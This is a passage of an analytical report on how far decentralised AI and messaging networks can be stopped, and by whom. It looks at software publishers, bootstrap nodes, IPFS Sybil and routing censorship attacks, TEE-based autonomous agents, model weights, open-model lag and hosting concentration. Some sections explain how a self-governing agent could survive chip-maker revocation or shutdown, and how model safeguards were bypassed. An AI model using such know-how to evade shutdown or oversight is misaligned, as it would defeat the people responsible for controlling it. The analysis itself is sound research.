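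Lin and Zhang expect such a market to start with an operator in charge, because they think a useful service first needs someone who is answerable for it. They plan for the operator to hand over its powers in four stages. In the first, outsiders supply graphics cards and the operator does everything else. In the second, independent monitors watch a public log, which prevents the operator from rewriting the accounts. In the third, independent auditors judge the work. In the fourth, several operators accept the same receipts and penalties, and only then would the network survive the departure of any one of them.

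BeeNet has reached the first stage. For now, it depends on a single operator, as Napster did. The operator assigns jobs, conducts audits and keeps accounts in its own credits. Lin and Zhang sent BeeNet 32 requests in October 2026 and got an answer to every one. However, the answers to their experimental requests all carried the same hardware label, so the test provided no evidence about how independent owners' machines behave.

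## Who controls the software, the directory and the keys

Many networks have no operator like BeeNet's, but the people who publish the client software or maintain the list of bootstrap nodes may still have considerable power over machines they don't own.

### A flaw in Bitmessage's main program

In February 2018 an attacker broke into some Bitmessage users' computers by sending them messages that exploited a flaw in version 0.6.2 of PyBitmessage, the official program. According to OSV's *CVE-2018-1000070* (2018), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the program could run part of a malformed message as code, and anyone on the network could send such a message.

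The attack worked only on recipients, so a node that only relayed the message was apparently safe. But Peter Šurda, a core developer, warned that recipients included everyone who had joined a *chan*, a public channel whose members share a key. One message to a busy chan could therefore expose many computers to the attack.

SecurityWeek's *Zero-Day Attack Prompts Emergency Patch for Bitmessage Client* reports that the attacker's script looked for Bitcoin wallets. The attacker also tried to open a remote connection to victims' computers, which would have given access to their other files. Šurda was one of the targets.

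The developers released a corrected version, 0.6.3.2, as source code and expected to have ready-made programs for Windows and macOS a day later. They could not install it on anyone's computer, so they could only urge people to upgrade or to go back to version 0.6.1, which they said did not have the flaw.

For a while, then, the attacker had more power over users' machines than the developers did. A government that found such a flaw could use it to delete the program instead of stealing bitcoins. It would not need an operator's help, and having many nodes would offer little protection if they all ran the same code.

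Wider use of a second, independently written program would have limited the damage. *Anonymity in Bitcoin and Bitmessage* (Krawisz, 2017) describes one such program, a rewrite of the Bitmessage protocol in another programming language, Go. It would very probably have been immune, since the flaw was in PyBitmessage's own code, but most people presumably used the official program.

Whoever publishes the main program also has some power over the network's rules. Warren, for example, planned to adjust the difficulty of the proof-of-work in new releases. A higher difficulty takes effect only once enough people have installed the new version. After that, other nodes refuse to pass on messages sent from the old version. Users can reject a change by not installing it, but few read the code before updating.

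### Who publishes the AI programs

Bittensor, a network that pays people in its own digital currency for supplying AI services, had a similar problem in 2024. Its users installed its software from PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024) reports that somebody used leaked PyPI credentials to upload a fake version 6.12.2 on 22 May, before the official release. The attacker had changed only one file, adding code that stole users' wallets.

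The attacker began to empty those wallets on the evening of 2 July and took about $8 million. According to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem*, the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor, noticed unusual transfers after 20 minutes. Fifteen minutes later it had put the network's validators, the nodes that check transactions, behind a firewall. No other node could connect to the blockchain, and all transactions stopped.

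In 2024 a single foundation was able to halt payments across a "decentralized" AI network in just over half an hour. It did so to protect its users, and few of them would have objected. People who ran models could presumably have left their machines on, but they could not have been paid for it.

The same weakness reappeared in March 2026. StepSecurity, a security company, found malicious code in version 4.0.2 of Bittensor's official wallet library, which handles users' private keys. That version stayed on PyPI for about two days.

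PyPI's administrators can also remove software on purpose. They can *quarantine* a project, which stops people from easily installing it (PyPI, 2024). They introduced quarantine to deal with harmful packages, but a court could presumably order them to use it on a banned AI network. People who already had the package would keep it and could copy it to others.

The smaller AI networks use the same few hosts. Petals' developers publish their program on PyPI and GitHub, and SwarmLLM directs new users to GitHub for a ready-made program. OpenTela's maintainers have more control, because a modified copy of their code can't join the original network without their signature.

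Apple and Google also have some control over software on phones. Apple removed Bitchat in China under an order that covered both its main store and TestFlight, its channel for trial versions, according to CoinGeek's *China orders Apple to take down Jack Dorsey Bitchat*. MacTech's *Apple removes Bitchat from its Chinese App Store* (2026) reports that the regulator relied on a rule requiring a security assessment for apps that can influence public opinion or mobilise people.

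Android users have had more freedom to install apps from outside the official store, but Google is making this harder. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google began to require verified developers in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September. The rules will apply worldwide in January 2027. According to *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026), people can still install an unverified app, but only after several extra steps and a 24-hour wait. People who need a messenger during a protest may not be able to wait a day. Developers can prevent this delay by verifying their identities, but that makes it easier for a government to find and prosecute them.

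Most AI nodes are desktop computers or servers, whose owners can install almost any software they like. Code hosts like GitHub therefore matter more to AI networks than app stores do.

### Blocking the bootstrap nodes

A new user who has the program still has to find the network. A returning BitTorrent user's program can reuse saved addresses or get new ones from people sharing the same file. A new installation has neither source and must rely on a bootstrap server, as Norberg, who was chief architect of BitTorrent, Inc., explained in *DHT Bootstrap Update* (2013). The company ran one that received several thousand requests a second.

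If a government blocked such a server, the network would shrink slowly as users left and no new ones could join. If 5% of users left each month, half would be gone after about 14 months.

The anonymity network I2P has this weakness because its program contains a short list of servers that give new users their first addresses. Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, notes in a summary of the 2018 study of I2P that blocking those servers keeps first-time users out entirely. It recommends also distributing first addresses by other routes, such as email, social media and copies of the server.

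Lists of bootstrap nodes go out of date even without a censor. In 2017 fuumind, a Tox user who could not connect, learned on the project's mailing list that the developers updated the nodes on the website, but that an installed program might still have the old ones. fuumind had tried two Tox programs and planned to install the latest code for one of them (*Why no bootstrap nodes serving on port 443/80?*, 2017). A less patient newcomer would probably have given up.

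Whoever keeps the list of bootstrap nodes decides which nodes are on it. In November 2018, a bug made it possible to knock Tox's bootstrap nodes offline. The keepers of Tox's list could not repair other people's nodes, so they gave notice and then removed those whose owners had not updated (nurupo, 2018, *Memory leak bug resulting in DoS discovered*, mailing list post). They kept the nodes that ran tox-rs, a separate version of the software without the bug. Having more than one version in use, as Tox did, would have helped Bitmessage nine months earlier.

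Someone who seized a bootstrap node could do more harm by keeping it running than by switching it off. They could use it to direct newcomers only to other nodes they controlled, so that the newcomers joined a false network. *Total Eclipse of the Heart* (2020) discusses this type of attack, called an *eclipse attack*, in which an attacker surrounds a node with hostile ones. In Tox, the hostile nodes could not read messages or impersonate a friend, because they would lack the keys, but they could stop messages from arriving. A newcomer who also had the address of one honest node should still be able to find the real network.

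### False identities

Nodes usually create their own identities, so an attacker can flood a directory with false ones (a *Sybil attack*). This can take few resources, as in the case of the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), a serverless network for storing files.

IPFS has a distributed hash table much like Tox's. Every file has an identifier, and the 20 nodes whose identifiers are closest to it keep a record of who has the file. Sridhar, Ascigil and colleagues (2023), in *Content Censorship in the InterPlanetary File System*, made chosen files impossible to find in four steps:

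1. The attacker generates keys until 20 of them have identifiers closer to the file's than any honest node's.
2. The attacker starts a node with each of those keys, all on one computer.
3. When the file's host next renews its record, it sends the record to the 20 closest nodes, which now all belong to the attacker.
4. Those nodes discard the record and answer searches as if they had never received it. Any older records on honest nodes expire within 48 hours.

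The attack cost about $4 in rented computing. To avoid harming anyone, the researchers hid only random files that they had published themselves.

The size of the network gave it little protection. If *N* honest nodes have random identifiers, a new random identifier has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being closer to the file than all of theirs. Finding 20 such identifiers therefore takes roughly 20 × (N + 1) tries, or around 500,000 for IPFS, which had about 25,000 nodes online. *Active Sybil Attack and Efficient Defense Strategy in IPFS DHT* (de Moura Netto, Cholez and Ignat, 2025) reports that an ordinary eight-core desktop computer can find enough identifiers in less than an hour and a half. By the same formula, that computer would need less than 15 hours for a network ten times as large, and about ten seconds for one with 50 nodes, which may be more typical of a volunteer AI network.

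In an earlier study, *Mapping the Interplanetary Filesystem*, Henningsen, Florian and colleagues replaced all the true records for a file in a private test network. Every search of the directory failed, but nodes could still get the file, because an IPFS node also requests files from all the nodes it is connected to directly, typically around 900 of them. Sridhar and colleagues replied that this backup is unreliable for new or unpopular files.

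The two findings are consistent. Henningsen and colleagues counted about 44,000 nodes, so a user with 900 connections is connected to about 2% of the network. If connections are random, that user has about a 98% chance of being connected to at least one node with a given file when 200 nodes have it, and about a 6% chance when only three do.

In a sharded AI network, each stage of the model may be stored on only a few servers, like an unpopular file. If Petals' directory has the same weakness as IPFS's, an attacker could stop a model by hiding the servers that hold one stage, even if every graphics card kept running.

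Both defences and attacks have improved. Sridhar and colleagues developed a way for nodes to detect when the identifiers around a file are suspiciously close together. The file's host then sends its record to every node in the neighbourhood, including the honest ones. The nodes detected about 99% of attacks, and this response defeated every attack they detected.

De Moura Netto and colleagues got past that defence by spacing their false nodes so that nothing looked unusual. The false nodes also answered searches with invented hosts. A search ends after ten answers, so it often ended before finding a real host. The attack hid files completely from users of the main IPFS program and made about 80% of searches fail when the improved defence was in use. The researchers proposed always sending records to the whole neighbourhood and keeping the paths of a search separate, which together stopped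 both kinds of attack in their tests.

The computer scientist John Douceur argued that no distributed system can fully resist false identities without a central authority to certify who is who. Such an authority could also refuse to certify people, so it would be a control point of the kind that these networks try to avoid. Norberg preferred a partial measure, requiring each BitTorrent node to derive its identifier from its internet address. This makes false identities harder to create because an attacker needs many addresses, but it doesn't stop someone who has them.

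A note in TokTok's specification leaves open why Tox handles full contact lists differently from the design it is based on, and how this affects Tox's resistance to poisoning. Poisoning means filling the directory with bad entries.

### Gateways and the routes between networks

An attacker can also block the route to the nodes. The internet consists of more than 77,000 separate networks, which announce to one another the addresses they can reach. Networks often accept false announcements, so the operator of one network can attract traffic meant for another and discard it.

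*Network-level Censorship Attacks in the InterPlanetary File System* (Matter and Tran, 2025) simulated such attacks on 3,000 pieces of IPFS content. A single malicious network could block 75% of the content for more than 57% of the nodes that might request it. The estimated cost was a few thousand dollars a month. The attack worked because a few cloud companies host many of the nodes, and often only a few nodes hold a given file.

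Blocking content for everyone was much harder, and an attacker could do it for only 0.5% to 8% of the content. If nodes also kept copies of one another's content, the share of nodes that an attacker could cut off fell to about 20%. IPFS is therefore vulnerable to partial censorship, but an attacker would usually fail to erase something completely.

Governments have found *gateways* easier to target. These are web servers that let people use IPFS without running a node. During the 2017 Catalan referendum, a voting app used IPFS to get around the Spanish government's blocks. In response, the government blocked the web address of one gateway but did not try to block IPFS as a whole. Anyone who ran a node could still reach the files, but most voters presumably did not run one.

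Some AI networks have gateways too, such as OpenTela's public entry point, because most people who want an answer from a model don't want to run a node. SwarmLLM's users run their own nodes. The project recommends its Discord channel as the fastest way to find other users and exchange node addresses. This gives people a second way to join if the bootstrap node fails, although the company that runs Discord could close the channel.

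### Keys that users make themselves

No authority issues users' keys in Bitmessage and Tox, so none can revoke them. Warren distrusted the certificate authorities that vouch for websites, and pointed to the hacking of one of them, DigiNotar. Iran used a false certificate signed with DigiNotar's key to intercept its citizens' connections to Google services such as Gmail.

The drawback is that nobody can revoke a stolen key either. According to TokTok's specification, a thief can impersonate the user, who then has to create a new identity. After the attack on PyBitmessage, Šurda had to assume that the attacker had his keys. In a tweet quoted by The Hacker News, he told people not to use his old addresses, and the emergency release included a new address for user support. People who saw neither the tweet nor the release could have kept writing to an address whose messages the attacker could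 read.

Keys are also only as safe as the program that stores them. Bittensor's users had their own keys too, but those who installed the fake package exposed their keys to a thief.

### Keys that chip makers control

The "sovereign" agents that run inside trusted execution environments (TEEs) depend on the chip's maker, which gives each processor a secret key and vouches for that key. The processor uses the key to sign a statement about the code it is running, a process called *attestation*. Anyone can check the signature against the maker's public key. This is how investors know that an agent, not its founder, controls the money.

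Chip makers also publish lists of TEE versions that are no longer trustworthy, usually because someone has found a flaw. *Teedao* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of TEEs whose members remove any node that fails attestation.

If the maker revokes a TEE, the agent inside would keep running. It could still spend its money, because a blockchain normally checks only the wallet's signature and not the chip that produced it. But if the agent hands its keys only to machines that pass attestation, it could not move to another revoked machine. Customers who check attestation might also leave.

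A chip maker and a hosting company could therefore stop an agent together, which neither could easily do alone. The host would shut down the machine, and the maker's revocation would keep the agent from restarting elsewhere with the same keys. But a maker would probably resist an order to revoke a whole type of chip to stop one agent, because that would harm everyone else who relies on it. The messaging app Signal, for instance, uses several types of TEE to protect its users' recovery keys.

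The machine's owner can cut the power. Xu and colleagues assume that a hostile owner can also delay or withhold everything a TEE sends. An owner who breaks into the TEE can also take the agent's keys and money, and researchers have found ways to break into TEEs from several makers.

Xu and colleagues built TeeDAO to remove the dependence on any one machine or type of chip. It splits a secret among 3*t* + 1 nodes and keeps working as long as no more than *t* of them fail or turn hostile at once. With 61 nodes, the largest number they tested, it can tolerate 20 such nodes.

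Surviving a sudden revocation by one chip maker is harder, because no maker may supply more than *t* of the nodes. Three makers could then supply at most 3*t* nodes, one too few, so the network needs at least four makers. This is possible, since Xu and colleagues list TEEs from Intel, AMD, Arm, IBM and the Chinese company Hygon. Their prototype used three types of TEE, but two were Intel's.

### What a fork costs

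People who think distributed AI can't be shut down have a good answer to much of this. Somebody can *fork* the software (copy the code and develop it separately) if its publisher turns hostile or disappears, and publish a new bootstrap list if the old one disappears.

Running a bootstrap server and starting a new network are both technically easy. BitTorrent, Inc. released the code of its bootstrap server so that anyone could run one. Petals lets people set up a private network among machines they trust, and its *Releases* mention a specific option for starting a new one.

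Getting people to move is harder. A new Petals network can't run a large model until enough owners of graphics cards have joined. If half the owners move, neither network may have enough cards. Bitmessage users who switch to a fork with the same rules can still exchange messages with everyone else, but a fork that changes the rules can split the network.

Users also have to decide which fork to trust, often in a hurry and after the official website has gone. An attacker can publish a fork too. The fake Bittensor package fooled people even though the real project was still running, and fooling them would be easier if several groups claimed to be the project's successor.

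A new bootstrap list has to be public enough for newcomers to find, so censors can find it too. Sending addresses privately between friends avoids this but keeps out people who don't know anyone on the network.

Forking can't replace a chip maker's keys. Anyone can copy TeeDAO's code, but nobody outside Intel can change the key an Intel processor uses for attestation. An agent's builders can switch to another maker's chips or do without attestation. Without it, customers have to trust somebody's claim about who controls the agent's money.

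## Who controls the model weights

People who fork an AI network get a copy of its code, but they also need a model to run. Messaging networks don't need anything equivalent, so a programmer could write a second Bitmessage program in Go from the published protocol. Nobody can write a model's weights from a description, because they come only from training, which takes an enormous amount of computing.

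Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. A graphics card doing 100 trillion operations a second would need about 1,800 years to do that many. A community can replace a lost messaging program by writing another, but it usually has to get a new model from somebody with a data centre.

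Much therefore depends on whether a network's nodes hold the weights themselves or send their requests to a company that does.

### When one company holds the weights

If a developer keeps a model's weights to itself (a *closed* model), other programs use the model through an *application programming interface* (API), a connection for sending requests and receiving answers. An agent network could have ten thousand nodes in fifty countries, but if they all used one company's API, that company could stop them all in an evening.

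In June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, withdrew two models soon after releasing them. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted organisations. Three days later the US government ordered it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for every customer.

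The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to recall a model but complied the same day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned on 1 July. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same dates and names the Commerce Department as the agency responsible.

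So the government needed only one company's cooperation to cut off users worldwide for more than two weeks. The weights were safe throughout, but no ordinary customer had a copy.

An agent network could have limited the damage by switching models, which is the kind of replacement that believers in unstoppable AI have in mind. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and many agent programs can send requests to a different company. But the strongest alternatives also had closed weights, so the network would still have depended on a company that could cut off its access.

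A developer can also change a closed model without turning it off. Fable 5 returned with a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks for risky requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time and that blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anyone who had built an agent on the June version had to accept the changes in the July version.

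### When anyone can copy them

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that helped people get them, but copies kept circulating. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published a model called WizardLM-2, then withdrew it within about a day because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the model put it back online.

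Modified versions published by other people also stay up if the original model disappears. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers accounted for 39% of model downloads on its site in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Many of them compress or adapt other people's models and publish the results.

This protection is much better for popular models than for obscure ones. According to news.baeke.info (2026), which summarizes a report on Hugging Face's public data, 85.6% of the models there have had fewer than 200 downloads. If the developer removed one of these, there might be no copy left that anyone could find.

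Storing a model's weights is also far easier than running the model. The largest Chinese open-weight model of 2026 has 2.78 trillion parameters. Compressed to 4 bits each, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive and takes about 31 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. Hobbyists who cannot run such a model can still keep a copy for someone who has the hardware.

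Developers who publish their weights also lose control over how people use them. Some attach a licence that restricts use, but they can enforce it only against people they can find and sue. Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable 5 because every request passed through its machines. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out that safeguards on open-weight models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access.

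### How far behind the open models are

People who want a model that nobody can withdraw have to accept a somewhat weaker one. Raschka (2026) measured the difference in days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on a general index of ability, then counted the days since that closed model's release. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

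Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Earlier models show no obvious trend in the lag at release. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up if the closed one was not clearly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months. It warns that the true gap may be larger, because leading companies don't always release their best models and because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private.

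*How far behind are open models* compares 17 tests and finds that open models were about four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. One plausible reason for the larger gap on private tests is that developers of open models work harder at raising scores on the public tests, which raises those scores more than it improves the models.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, revised its main index in October so that 60% of it depends on private questions or answers. The best open model scored 12 points below the best closed one, compared with 3 points on the previous version. The old index may have overstated how well open models perform. Since the tests changed, the wider gap doesn't mean that open models had fallen further behind.

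The 12-point figure understated the gap, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was counted as open eight days before Moonshot released the weights. The best models that people could download on 27 October were 26 points behind and scored lower than Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Moonshot could presumably have decided during those eight days not to release the weights, and users elsewhere would then have had no way to get the model.

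Open models therefore seem to trail the best closed models by roughly three to six months on common tests, and the gap could well be closer to nine months on unfamiliar work. People who rely on a single home graphics card are further behind. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for such a card have caught up with the best closed models within a year.

### Who publishes the next one

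Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Moonshot makes Kimi, Z.ai makes GLM, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have each published several major models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that total downloads of Chinese open models had overtaken those of American ones by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million by March 2026. Amazon, Google and OpenAI in the United States and Mistral in France have also published weights.

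None of these companies has to publish the weights of its next model. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B openly in 2024, but Epoch AI lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an API. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but has not released the weights of Qwen 3.6 Plus.

Governments may also discourage publication. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued that China's leaders wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. In October the government proposed export controls that would cover overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but not API access to them, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners might then be able to use such a model but not keep a copy. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine,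 photovoltaic technologies* (2026) says the draft exempts technology that is already open source, so models now in circulation would remain available.

### Whether a network could train its own

If companies stopped publishing weights, a network that wanted a better model would have to train one. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of training that people often confuse. In *distributed* training, one organisation coordinates machines in several places, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre. In *decentralised* training, a community contributes the machines and nobody is in charge. A network could stop depending on AI companies only through decentralised training.

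Both usually rely on *data parallelism*. Each site trains its own copy of the model on a different share of the data, which changes the copy's weights. The sites then combine their changes so that all the copies match, and repeat the process. Inside a data centre, machines do this constantly over very fast cables. Newer methods let the copies train separately for longer, which often cuts communication by a factor of up to 500. When the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet, the machines combined their changes only once every 38 minutes.

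Raw computing power may not be the main obstacle. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers donated computer time to study proteins, had about 280,000 graphics cards at its peak and passed 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, the arithmetic for training Kimi K2.5 would take about 67 days. Kryś and colleagues caution against converting Folding@home's speed directly into training time, because training is a very different kind of work. Many home graphics cards have too little memory for it, and they would spend much of their time waiting for data.

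In a fully decentralised design, the nodes would also assign the work among themselves, check it with cryptographic proofs and replace members that dropped out. No project that Kryś and colleagues knew of had managed all of this. Covenant-72B, which came later, is still small compared with the models that companies publish. The largest Chinese open model in each month of 2026 had 10 to 39 times as many parameters. The difference in computation per token is probably smaller, because many very large models use only some of their weights for each token.

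Data parallelism also requires each volunteer to have room for the whole model. Toth and Oprisa designed BlockTrain to avoid this. Normally a few layers can't learn by themselves, because the correction to an early layer depends on what all the later layers do with its output. BlockTrain gives each block of layers its own task. The block gets some text and a copy of the correct continuation with random noise added, and has to recover the original continuation. Different blocks train with different amounts of noise. In each round, a coordinator or a group of peers publishes the current weights of every block, then averages the changes returned by all the workers with the same block.

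To produce text, the finished model starts with pure noise and cleans it up in stages, using the appropriate block at each stage.

In the paper's longest test, on a single graphics card, a small model split into three blocks did almost as well as an ordinary model trained as a whole. Toth and Oprisa measured *perplexity*, the number of equally likely options that would leave a model as unsure as it was, on average, about the next byte (roughly, the next character) of Wikipedia text. The split model reached 3.89 and the ordinary model about 3.74.

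Splitting the model into more blocks made it worse. In shorter runs with twelve layers in total, perplexity was 9.0 with three blocks and 15.3 with twelve. This is a drawback for a volunteer network, because smaller blocks would let more people join with cheap hardware.

Toth and Oprisa also trained a model over public internet addresses. The run moved about 15 gigabytes of data, and the model's perplexity fell from 265 to about 6. This shows that the method can work outside a single machine, but a model this size is very far from a useful successor to Kimi. In their main test with several workers, a coordinator averaged the changes, so whoever ran it could have stopped the training.

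A network might do better to improve a model that somebody else has published. Kryś and colleagues think *post-training*, the further training that gives a finished model new skills, suits slow connections particularly well. The early evidence is mixed. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that Prime Intellect post-trained with a decentralised method, seemed to perform worse than the model it started from, although the method may not have been the cause.

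Kryś and colleagues also expect the big companies to keep their lead, because they can adopt any useful technique from decentralised projects and apply it to far more chips. For now, a decentralised network can keep up only if a company keeps publishing weights.

### Whether an old model is good enough

People who expect distributed AI to survive can reply that it doesn't need to keep up with newer models. An old model doesn't get worse, and it may already be good enough for what its users want.

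This is convincing for many ordinary tasks. A model that can translate a letter or write a small program today will still be able to do so in five years. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks that customers had been paying Anthropic for. Copies of these two models would still be valuable even if no company ever published another.

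The argument is also convincing for some harmful jobs. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Someone with the weights could try this with each new batch of fixes before it reaches users.

The Fable 5 episode supports the same conclusion. Anthropic tested several other models and found that all of them could produce the attack demonstration that Fable 5 had produced for the Amazon researchers. One was Kimi K2.7, from the company that had published the weights of K2.6. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted its own model back on sale, but it named the models, so other people could check.

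An old model is less useful against an opponent who has a new one. Britain's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that the best open model, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking tasks, down from six to ten months in earlier tests. Its American counterpart, CAISI, considered GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The gap is short because Chinese companies keep releasing new models. If the releases stopped, an attacker with GLM-5.3 would face defenders whose tools improved every few months, and might eventually succeed only against systems that nobody was maintaining. An agent that had to earn money in competition with newer agents would have the same problem.

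## Who controls the hardware, the hosting and the money

Weights need a machine to run on, and unlike a Bitmessage node, a node that runs a large model costs a noticeable amount to keep on. Lin and Zhang assume a graphics card that draws 350 watts and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running one card all year would then cost about $245. Running 63 of them, enough to hold three copies of a trillion-parameter model, would cost about $15,500 a year.

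A determined group of hobbyists could pay that. If the cards were in 63 homes, nobody would find them by looking for unusual electricity use, which is one way to find a data centre. But the cards themselves are expensive, so many people rent them from a hosting company, which can end the rental.

### Where the machines are

There is no reliable map of the decentralised AI networks. OpenTela is easy to locate because one Swiss supercomputing centre houses all the clusters that run its models. BeeNet uses graphics cards in people's homes and some machines belonging to its operator. Lin and Zhang's test answers carry the hardware label "RTX 4090", which does not show where the cards were or who owned them.

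io.net, a marketplace for renting other people's graphics cards, lists 327,000 registered devices. But Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, puts the number active on a typical day at 2,000 to 7,000. The larger figure includes old registrations and fake devices from 2024. Wu adds that most nodes in distributed AI networks are in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich states, and that no independent body checks what the networks say about their size.

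The best measurements come from Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. Ollama normally accepts requests only from its owner, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet, with no password required. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet for such servers daily for a year, ending in February 2026, and found 152,137 addresses in total and about 16,000 on the last day. The servers show where people put AI machines when nobody is planning the layout, though they don't form a network and many of their owners probably don't know that strangers can use them.

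The servers were spread over 157 countries and regions, but five of these had 70% of the total, counting each server once for every day it was online. China had 29%, the United States 22%, Germany 9%, France 7% and Hong Kong 3%. Ten companies hosted 47%, led by Alibaba Cloud with almost 10%.

It is less clear how many of the machines are in people's homes. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a similar study by a security company's research team, found 175,108 servers and placed 32% of them on home and telecom networks. A second way of sorting the same servers put 56% on the networks of phone and broadband companies. Xu and colleagues could identify only about 10% of theirs as home or telecom machines, but they could not tell what kind of machine was behind more than half of their addresses.

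Home machines also seem less dependable. They made up about 9% of the addresses that Xu and colleagues saw on only one day, and 1% of those they saw on more than 180 days. Part of this drop is probably due to home addresses changing, which can make one machine look like several short-lived ones. But SentinelLABS also found that the always-on servers behaved more like cloud services. The most dependable machines may therefore be the ones that a hosting company can switch off.

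Most of these servers run small models. The most common size is 8 to 14 billion parameters, usually compressed to 4 bits, so the studies provide little evidence that volunteers could host models as large as the best Chinese ones.

Blockchain nodes cluster too. Kiffer and colleagues found that more than half of the active nodes were in the United States and Germany, and over 80% were in nine countries. Solana, a blockchain that needs powerful machines, relies heavily on data centres, so most of its nodes are on a handful of companies' networks. AI nodes also need powerful machines, so they will probably cluster in the same way.

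Price tends to concentrate the work, even in a network that starts out well spread. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposed design for distributed inference, warns that always choosing the cheapest provider may send most of the work to just a few. The network could cap each operator's share of sensitive work, but users might then pay more and wait longer.

Many agents also depend on tools that run on other people's servers, such as a search engine or a calendar. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) traced 76 such servers and found 65 of them on the network of one company, Cloudflare. Cloudflare often passes traffic on to machines elsewhere, so the servers themselves may be more scattered than this suggests. Their owners would still have to find another provider if Cloudflare dropped them.

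### Identity checks and closed accounts

A government that wants to stop nodes in data centres can start with the companies that rent out the machines. Ansari cites a proposal by Egan and Heim that the United States should make these companies check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks check theirs. Such checks suit training better than inference, because few customers need thousands of chips for months, while someone who rents one card to serve a model looks like many other small customers. Ansari notes that the checks would have to handle very many small, automated requests.

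An identity check doesn't stop anything by itself, but it tells the authorities whom to prosecute. Closing the account stops the node at once.

Hosting companies could easily find many of the nodes. Ollama normally uses the same port number on every machine, and Xu and colleagues suggest that hosting companies look for it and warn customers whose servers are open to strangers, to protect them from hackers. The companies could use the same search to find servers and shut them down, although a network designed to avoid this would use a different port.

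A single sweep would soon lose most of its effect. Each day, Xu and colleagues saw about 775 new addresses appear and about 761 disappear, so hosts would have to keep searching.

SentinelLABS concludes that the exposed servers are "impossible to 'turn off' through centralized action". This is true if it means that no single company or government can turn them off. But the ten largest hosts in Xu and colleagues' data come from only four countries. Three are Chinese and host 17% of the servers, four are American (15%), two are German (11%) and one is French (4%). If those four governments agreed, they could remove almost half of the servers by ordering ten companies to act, though getting China and the United States to agree would be the hard part.

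In October 2025, a failure at Amazon's cloud service took the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and several similar companies offline within minutes, according to Wu. Bitcoin and Ethereum kept running because their nodes are spread over many hosts, but customers of those companies couldn't reach their accounts. Users of a distributed AI network would likewise lose access if they all reached it through one website and that website went offline.

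### Chips, tokens and internet connections

Export controls limit who can buy hardware. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and a year later it extended the rules to the RTX 4090, the gaming card named in BeeNet's answers. Such controls make new cards scarcer and more expensive, but they don't affect cards that people already own. After more than two years of controls, China had more open Ollama servers than any other country. This is only weak evidence that the controls failed, because small models run well on hardware that the controls never covered.

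Money may be an easier target than hardware, at least for networks that pay their node owners. Chutes, the leading part of the Bittensor network, pays out 20 to 40 times as much in digital tokens as it earns from customers, according to Wu, so nearly all of an owner's income depends on other people buying the tokens. Most people buy and sell them through exchanges, companies that need licences and bank accounts. If a government made the big exchanges drop a network's token, the token's price would probably fall, and many owners would switch their cards off or rent them to someone else.

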